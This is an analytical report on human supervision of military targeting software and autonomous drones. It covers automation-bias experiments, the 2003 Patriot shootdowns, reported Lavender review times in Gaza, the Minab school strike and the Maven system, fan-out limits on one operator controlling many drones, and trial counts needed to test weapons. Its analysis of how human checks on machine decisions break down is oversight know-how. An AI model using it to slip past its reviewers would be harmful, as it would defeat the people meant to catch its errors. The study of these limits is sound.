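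Suppose these miss rates applied to attacks that a machine proposes. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, 1.6% of all proposals are wrong and get past the reviewer. If a better machine is wrong only 1% of the time, that figure falls to 0.3%. The better machine is still much safer, but although it makes a tenth as many errors, the number that get past the reviewer falls only about fivefold, because the reviewer catches 70% of errors instead of 84%. At one error in a thousand, the catch rate could fall further. Armed forces that test their operators on an early, error-prone version of a weapon will overestimate how reliably those operators catch errors in a later one.

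People also miss more of a machine's failures when its reliability is constant. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers three jobs in a simulated cockpit, one of which was to watch an automated engine monitor for failures. Volunteers whose monitor was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable caught about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between good and bad spells caught about four-fifths. When watching the monitor was the only job, people caught nearly all the failures. This suggests that an operator who only has to watch one screen would catch more failures than a fighter pilot who also has to supervise an uncrewed wingman.

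### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on the system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant for nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and a radar track is easier to misread. The Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each engagement, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in 1992 and says his warning had no effect.

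In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had identified the plane as an enemy missile, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). A British inquiry found that the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew thought it was coming for them. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed and did not answer the battery's query. The battery had recently arrived, lacked full communications and had about sixty seconds to decide, according to flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a polemical blog post whose time limit agrees with the British inquiry. The Patriot crew therefore had little chance to check the identification with anyone else.

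Commanders responded by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that a person would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the launchers prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

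These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, by Hawley's count. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise error rate, but two errors in 11 are hard to attribute to bad luck.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study, complained of a "lack of vigilance", an apparent "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed and an "unwarranted trust in automation". His complaints closely match the three problems that psychologists had found in laboratory experiments. Training had made the lack of cognizance worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track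 of everything else in the sky had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also examined the Patriot's performance and concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

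Hawley mostly blames the Army, which he says trusted the system naively, prepared its crews badly for supervising it and never accepted that watching a machine is a different job from operating one. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases in a theory of how flawed software development contributes to military accidents.

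The panel's remedy, more operator control, would have helped more in the second shootdown than in the first. If the batteries had needed approval for each shot, the order to get ready would not have launched a missile in the second. But the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had a wrong label, no reply from the aircraft and about a minute to decide, and a person in that position might well have approved the shot. That crew needed a second source of information at least as much as the power to veto a shot.

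### Experiments with advice from AI

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran the largest study of automation bias in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. People's reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent they were told the adviser was.

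That pattern is a concern for armed forces because a short introductory course could move recruits from mild distrust to overconfidence. We cannot infer from the study how large the effect would be in a military unit, since the participants were members of the public who answered online, and no lives depended on their answers.

Some medical studies have tested professionals on the work they normally do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience judged about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%.

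In a newer trial, reported in the 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without such errors. The doctors given the flawed advice scored about 73%, and the others scored about 85%. The training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

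These experiments are about the closest public evidence to target review. A radiologist and a targeting officer both look at an image that software has already labelled, and both can ask for more information. But the officer usually doesn't learn which judgments were wrong, and faces an enemy who hides things on purpose.

### What the Air Force's planning trials measured

The best recent evidence for human-machine teaming comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second sprint, held over two weeks in Las Vegas in August 2025, compared how people handled battle-management problems with software and without it. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. Two companies' tools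 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Early reports conflicted on how good the AI tools' plans were. Breaking Defense reported that a Space Force general said in September 2025 that not all the plans an AI tool had written in an Air Force experiment were viable. The Air Force gave better figures for the third sprint, held later that year. It said experts judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the plans people produced unaided in about 19 minutes. If these figures hold up, the software was better as well as faster, and the common assumption that a person improves whatever a machine proposes looks doubtful for this kind of task.

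However, the 97% is the best tool's result, and the Air Force was reporting on its own programme. Air Force Materiel Command's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) adds that Canada and the United Kingdom took part in such experiments, so allied officers have at least seen the tools at work. The trials also did not measure supervision. Staff using a planning aid can compare several suggestions for which aircraft should do what before anything happens. The published results do not include how often people noticed a bad plan among the good ones, which is the number that matters for a weapon.

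The software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. A staff officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to review the solutions to one problem, so in practice the software must also choose the few that anyone reads.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. By that measure, combinations tended to do worse on decisions but better on tasks that involved creating something. They also did better where the person alone outperformed the AI. Drone warfare probably still has tasks where people outperform the machine. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting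 push* (2026), that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A person can help by finding the rest, but that is a different skill from rejecting false targets.

### How far a reviewer's hour goes

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to one reviewer. If a proper review takes three minutes, a reviewer who takes no breaks can properly review only 20 of them, or one in three.

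Suppose 5% of the proposals, or three an hour, are wrong, and a proper review catches 80% of errors. A reviewer who checks 20 proposals at random and approves the rest unexamined will catch an average of 0.8 errors an hour and let 2.2 wrong targets pass. That is 27% of all errors, even though the reviewer catches 80% of those in the proposals examined. Three reviewers could check the whole list and catch 80%. A single reviewer could also concentrate on the riskiest proposals, such as those in towns, if the software can identify them. The most tempting choice is to spend a minute on each proposal, which makes it possible to report that a human reviewed all 60.

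The same arithmetic suggests that speed alone was not necessarily the obstacle in Iran. Central Command claims to have struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each for three minutes would take 50 hours, or slightly more than two reviewers working round the clock. But checking whether a building has changed its use takes much longer. If it takes two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours. A staff can manage that over several weeks before a war, but doing it in one day would require more than 80 people working at any one time.

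### Review times in Gaza

The shortest reported review times come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the Lavender system at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and approved its wide use on that basis.

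If these accounts are accurate, the review could catch very few errors. Checking for a male voice would stop an attack on a woman whom the system had mistaken for a fighter, but not on a policeman, a fighter's brother or a man with the same name, and the officers described errors of that kind. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though being marked did not mean being attacked.

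The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must independently verify each target. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because neither the logs nor the sample check is public. The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, and others may have taken longer.

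The officer also said that he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 90 targets take half an hour, so he probably had time to check more carefully, unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. His account suggests that commanders had decided how much checking was enough, and more reviewers would not have changed that.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between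 the school and the compound and a separate entrance to the school.

At least one person, an intelligence analyst, had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool that had no connection to the official database from which the military builds its target lists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times over the years, but nobody updated the database. American targeting doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets beforehand. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*,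 it is unclear whether anyone asked for a detailed comparison of old and new images of this site.

Sources told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that the databases also warned senior commanders that intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that the commanders approved strikes anyway, including this one, for "expediency". This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode a computer's correct warning to save time.

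AI's role is less certain. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven works with Anthropic's Claude model. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. This does not establish that the software proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list or affected how carefully anyone checked it. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether AI had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. Former officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had fed Maven old data. In October, however, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited a Bloomberg investigation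 which found that the Pentagon's investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Pentagon had not yet released their report.

The two accounts are compatible. Old data could have produced the wrong target, and confidence in a fast, polished system could have discouraged people from questioning it. Lawfare similarly argues that bad data probably caused the strike and that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. Only the review logs could show whether confidence in the system discouraged questions in Minab.

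Lavender and Maven are both decision-support systems, so neither case shows an autonomous weapon choosing its own target. An operator approving a drone's attack may be worse at catching errors than these reviewers were, since the operator will often have less time and a worse view of the target.

Minab also exposes a weakness in the way people usually reckon the value of a reviewer. Multiplying a machine's error rate by a general human miss rate assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching this machine's errors as at catching any others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes a ratio to test that assumption:

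coincident-failure ratio = observed rate of escaped errors ÷ (machine's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on independently planted errors)

A ratio of 1 means that the machine and its reviewers fail independently. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers miss 20% of planted errors. If the failures are independent, 1% of proposals will be wrong and get through. If 3% do, the ratio is 3, and the reviewers are missing 60% of the machine's own errors. Reviewers in Minab who had only the old database and old images could have looked for an hour without finding the mistake, because their information was wrong in the same way as the software's.

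### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Making people judge before they see the machine's answer is the most direct remedy for automation bias. Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the reverse order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A targeting staff that judged first would probably approve fewer wrong attacks but veto more correct ones. It would also have to do the work twice, which is feasible for a list of fixed buildings but not for a ship under missile attack.

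Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that making people think before they accepted a machine's advice reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a military that chooses software by asking operators what they prefer could end up with a less safe version.

Planted errors can help reviewers catch rare faults. Airport security already inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people from dismissing rare ones too readily afterwards. Target reviewers could practise this way at the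 start of a shift. Planting false targets in a live list would test reviewers more realistically, but a weapon could be fired at one, so the software would have to make that impossible.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A reviewer who rejects every bus labelled as a tank may still approve a school that the database lists as a barracks. An exercise that included outdated records, with the correct information where the reviewer could find it, would have tested for what went wrong in Minab.

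The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research up to 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The radiologists' results are more favorable to experience. Hawley, who led the Army's effort to improve Patriot crews after 2003, thinks that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. These views are consistent if training means long practice at spotting when the machine is wrong. A lecture on automation bias costs much less but probably does little.

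Supervisors can also watch how operators behave. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance as part of a design method, but they have not tested this. An officer who approves 400 proposals in a row may be approving them without scrutiny, or the machine may be excellent. Supervisors would have to check some of the 400 to find out which.

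The most promising remedy for errors like the one in Minab is a second source of information. Some targeting experts would like software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine, the Los Angeles Times reports. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI effort in June 2026. The school had its own website, so even a crude comparison might have caught the error. But commanders reportedly went ahead despite existing warnings. Another automated flag would help only if someone had the time and authority to hold the strike until an analyst had checked the target. Central Command's civilian-harm team might have done some of that work, but it had been cut from ten people to one before officials restored a few posts, according to Straight Arrow News.

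## How many weapons one person can supervise

One person can send out a hundred machines with a few commands, but can look after only about two to nine that regularly need help. If the machines attack at about the same time, one person can properly judge only a few attacks. The promise that a person will supervise every attack depends on this last limit, but claims that one operator can run a swarm usually rest on evidence about sending machines out.

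### Why armed forces want a higher ratio

A strike with one small drone typically involves three to six people, so drone warfare takes a lot of personnel. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that Russia's drone force had grown from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). He expected it to reach Moscow's reported target of 168,000 by the end of the year. He was estimating an enemy's strength, so the figures are rough.

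If every drone needs its own pilot, an army cannot fly more drones at once than it has pilots, however cheaply factories can build them. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes human attention as the limiting factor and one-to-many control as the way round it. Ukraine has an especially strong reason to try this because it is short of soldiers. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns five bombers to one operator to save manpower. The saving is smaller than the ratio suggests, because people still have to carry, arm, launch and repair each drone.

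### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without neglecting any of them. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculates it from neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring it back to full performance.

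Suppose an operator has just finished with one drone. Until that drone needs help again, the operator is free to help others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the original drone gives the formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can manage alone for 300 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 60 seconds of attention (its interaction time), the operator can help five others in the meantime, so the fan-out is six. If jamming makes the drones lose their way sooner and makes each one harder to put right, neglect time might halve to 150 seconds and interaction time might double to 120. The fan-out would then fall to 2.25, so in practice the operator could supervise only two drones instead of six.

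The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many uncrewed wingmen a fighter pilot could supervise. In good conditions, each drone takes 60 seconds out of every 360, or a sixth of someone's time. A pilot who can spare a quarter of their attention from flying and fighting could supervise only one drone. Under jamming, each drone takes 44% of someone's time, so this pilot couldn't supervise even one. There appears to be no public measurement of how many wingmen a pilot can direct in realistic combat, so these estimates could be too high or too low.

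The number of robots one person can keep moving varies widely even in simple simulations. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), people raced to find ten targets in a maze using up to 18 simulated robots, with cash prizes for the fastest. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving at once when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 5.1 when the robots could plan a path round nearby obstacles, and 9.1 when the path-planning robots were in a less cluttered maze. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one moving all the time. These robots never crashed and faced no enemy, so a fast drone over a town would probably need more help than they did.

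### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that the machines are identical and perform independently of one another. The Russian V2U attack drone shows how the second assumption can fail. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a group of V2Us that attack in an order set by the colours of their wings. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and take its followers with it, so the operator would have to correct several drones after a single mistake.

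The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but it probably grows with the size of the group. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and remembering takes longer when the robots are in more varied situations. Better controls mostly speed up giving the command, which Olsen and Wood found was a minor part of the total.

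Operators also step in earlier than they need to. When Olsen and Wood measured neglect time by letting robots run alone, the results were longer than the times people actually left robots alone, because people saw trouble coming or did not trust the robot to handle it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out, and that the error grows with the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's real ability. In the example above, an operator who trusts each drone for only 120 of its 300 seconds can handle three drones instead of six. An operator who trusts the drones too much may take on more than six and leave some alone for too long.

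For weapons, the biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues note that a stricter standard shortens neglect time. A cargo drone may be performing acceptably if it is flying in roughly the right direction. An armed drone that attacks unless someone stops it must also not be about to hit the wrong target. If it can strike within 20 seconds of spotting a vehicle, the operator cannot safely ignore it for longer than that while it is searching. With 20 seconds of neglect time and 60 seconds of interaction time, the formula gives 1.33, so the operator can supervise only one drone, and better navigation would not change that.

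### When several machines need help at once

The formula uses averages, so it assumes in effect that machines need help one at a time. In combat, several will often need it at once. If a jammer hits all six drones in the first example together and each repair still takes a minute, the operator helps one immediately, but the sixth waits five minutes. If a drone can wait no more than two minutes before it crashes or runs off course, the operator reaches three in time and loses the other three. The operator's average workload over that hour may still look manageable.

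Even without a jammer, the time drones spend waiting for their operator can greatly reduce the number one person can supervise. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a simulation of one person controlling several drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation and not realising that a drone needed them. In a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, predicted capacity still fell by 36%. With these reductions, a capacity of six drones would fall to two in the worst case and about four in the highly automated system.

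Staggering launches can avoid some of these waits. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a new system in which cargo drones take off one after another, fly themselves to the destination and need a pilot only for the final minutes. The operator switches between them with one click. If each flight lasted 20 minutes and the last three needed manual control, one person could handle six drones launched at least three minutes apart. If all six arrived together, the last would have to circle for 15 minutes. The ministry says that one battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, but it does not give the number of drones per operator. Staggered launches help when the operator's own side controls the timing, but enemy jamming can make several drones fail at once.

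### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best-known evidence for much larger groups comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Two teams led by defence companies took swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns where the US Army practises urban fighting. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

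The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the real swarm. The team had prepared mission plans. When the commander gave a signal, software sent groups of vehicles to survey buildings, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries were running low. The commander added orders as information came in, often by choosing a building and letting the software pick the vehicles.

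Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score about every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. About 3% of the 12,181 scores reached that level. The share was 16% during the busiest 35 minutes, when important visitors were watching and the team launched as many vehicles as it could. Both commanders were atypical users because they had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017.

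The scores could be too low. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers had to estimate visual workload, a large part of this job, using an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The figure of 100 robots also overstates how many real robots the commander supervised at once. On the visitors' day the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but the team had only 91 real ones ready, so at least 12 were simulated. The 103 were also not all active at once, since the shift lasted two hours and a drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

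Technical problems, not just the number of vehicles, sometimes made the work hard. The longest spell of overload, just over four minutes, came while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to about 30 simulated vehicles. At another point the position data arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander recalled, "We were flying blind." The same commander felt "red lined" when picking each vehicle by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose. In one shift this meant launching only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, when a wrong choice could have endangered the safety crew. This was probably the closest the commanders came to judging individual actions that could hurt someone, and it left them little attention for anything else.

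Nobody in the exercise had to judge a real target or approve a lethal attack. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read each tag, software looked up what it represented, and the robot "neutralised" enemies over Bluetooth. The tags were designed to be easy to read, so the commander had little reason to doubt the labels. Checking them would have been difficult, because the team had found live video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, when the images were poor and there was too little bandwidth. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. They did not measure how often a commander would notice a wrong label, and a person with a comfortable workload can still miss errors through fading attention or automation bias.

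The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and kept the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. That team's commander followed the situation without directly commanding the swarm, an operator turned the plan into orders, and a "health engineer" watched the network and the individual vehicles. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* uses delivery drones as its example, and the evidence that one person can supervise a swarm is much stronger for delivery drones than for armed ones.

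### Smaller groups in Ukraine

Ukrainian units reportedly use far smaller groups in combat. The Straits Times describes an early success by the Ukrainian company Swarmer with one operator, one scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25.

Alex Fink, Swarmer's chief executive, said that people still choose the targets and that the technology cannot yet be trusted to decide whether a target is relevant, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (May 2026). The head of Ukraine's defence AI centre said in the same report that swarms were still being tested. Yaroslav Azhniuk called swarms "completely overrated", although his company, The Fourth Law, makes autonomy software for drones and wants to use AI to run vast numbers of them.

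Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, deals with part of the waiting problem. Its drones fly to an area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. Circling gives the operator time to look at one target before turning to the next, although the drones use up their batteries while they wait.

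### Judging each attack

When a person must review every proposed attack, the number of attacks matters more than the number of machines. At three minutes per review, a person who takes no breaks can review 20 attacks an hour. That covers five drones that each propose four attacks an hour, or 20 drones that each propose one, if the proposals are evenly spaced.

A swarm of single-use drones is likely to attack over a much shorter period. If 100 drones each find a different target, reviewing all the targets would take one person 300 minutes. If the drones can circle for only ten minutes, the swarm would need 30 reviewers, even if one person could launch and steer it. Cutting each review to the 20 seconds reported from Gaza would reduce the number to four, but they would probably catch few errors.

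Better software will probably let one person steer and monitor more weapons at once, because each one can be left alone for longer. It won't necessarily help that person tell faster whether a truck is carrying soldiers or civilians. Judging targets takes less work mainly when many weapons share one. A person can check an armoured column carefully once for all five bombers sent against it, as long as they attack only that column and it is still a lawful target when they arrive. If a swarm spreads out to find its own targets, the person has to judge each target separately.

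## What testing can prove before a weapon is fielded

Armed forces need only about 30 trials without a mistake to show that a weapon and its operator are wrong in fewer than one attack in ten. Showing that they are wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and the result holds only while the software, the crews and the conditions stay close to those in the tests. They rarely stay close for long when the software learned from examples and an enemy is trying to fool it. Testers can run fewer live trials, but only by relying on assumptions that are hard to check.

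### How many trials it takes

If a weapon and its operator complete n trials without a wrong attack, their true failure rate, p, is probably low but may not be zero. A team that fails once in 500 attacks, for example, will usually get through 100 without failing. If every trial has the same chance of failure and no trial affects another, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time. To find it, we set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

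upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a weapon completes 100 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740, because a weapon with a higher failure rate is more likely to get through a given number of trials with at most one failure than with none.

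| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one wrong attack a day at the pace Central Command claims for its first day against Iran. Running 2,995 live trials at 20 a day would take 150 days.

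Requiring zero failures also rejects many good weapons. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than this standard, but has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If the plan allows one failure in about 4,740 trials, the chance of rejecting that weapon drops to about 8%. Testers have to choose such a plan in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials after each failure until the weapon passes will approve bad weapons more than 5% of the time.

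### Where the assumptions fail

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent. But 30 flights over one range on one morning share the same light, ground and target vehicles, and perhaps the same operator, so if the first goes well, the others probably will too. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 30 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 2,995 trials then provide about as much information as 768 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 250. Spreading the trials over more days, places and crews makes the results less alike, but costs more.

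The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If only 150 of the 2,995 trials took place in towns, the bound for towns is 3 ÷ 150, or 2%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of factors such as visibility, vegetation, bystanders and enemy actions. Even ten factors with four settings each give more than a million combinations.

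A well-designed set of a few dozen trials can include every pair of settings in that ten-factor example, which exposes many faults that depend on one or two factors. For traditional hardware, engineers can often use physics to predict what happens between the conditions they tested. The guidebook warns that learned software may have no underlying model that allows such predictions. In its example, a vehicle's vision software might learn to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. The vehicle could then pass every trial with stop signs but also brake for a red barn.

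An enemy can make the problem much worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose a targeting model mislabels one ordinary scene in 10,000, but nearly every scene that contains a certain kind of camouflage netting. If no test includes the netting, the model will probably pass. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and hangs the netting everywhere, the model will fail far more often than it did in testing. The guidebook points out that adversaries conceal their tactics and try to mislead observers, so testers can't simply collect the right examples in advance.

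In adversarial testing, a team searches for conditions that make the weapon fail. This is a good way to find faults before an enemy does, but it does not yield a failure rate, because the team looks for the worst cases instead of sampling typical ones. If the team finds no faults, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or imagination.

### What an update does to the evidence

The 3 ÷ n formula applies only to the version of the software that was tested, so reprogramming the weapon can quickly make the results out of date. Ukraine's experience with jamming suggests that a weapon without frequent updates may soon stop working, and American policy provides for updates. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, and it also requires tests confirming that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

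If a developer releases new software every two weeks and testers run 20 live trials a day, they can complete 280 trials on each version. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.1%. On that schedule, live trials of the current version alone could never show that the failure rate is as low as one in 1,000.

Testers would naturally want to count some of the older evidence. If each old trial is worth a fraction w of a new one, the bound becomes:

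upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (new clean trials + w × old clean trials)

With 2,995 old clean trials, restoring the original bound would take about 1,500 new trials if w is one half and about 2,700 if w is one tenth. Testers cannot derive w from statistics alone, so they have to argue for a value based on what the developer changed. This is easier when engineers have separated critical from non-critical software, as the Department of Defense guidebook recommends. A correction to a battery display, for example, should not affect target recognition. The effects of retraining a targeting model are harder to contain, because retraining can change the model's response to any image, including images it used to label correctly.

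The directive requires retesting after changes. The services must check that an update has not degraded critical safety features, and they must use automated tools such as simulation where feasible. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require operational testing of the whole system. These rules would cover a new mode that lets a drone search for targets by itself. It is less clear how much live testing they would require for a retrained model that runs in the same modes.

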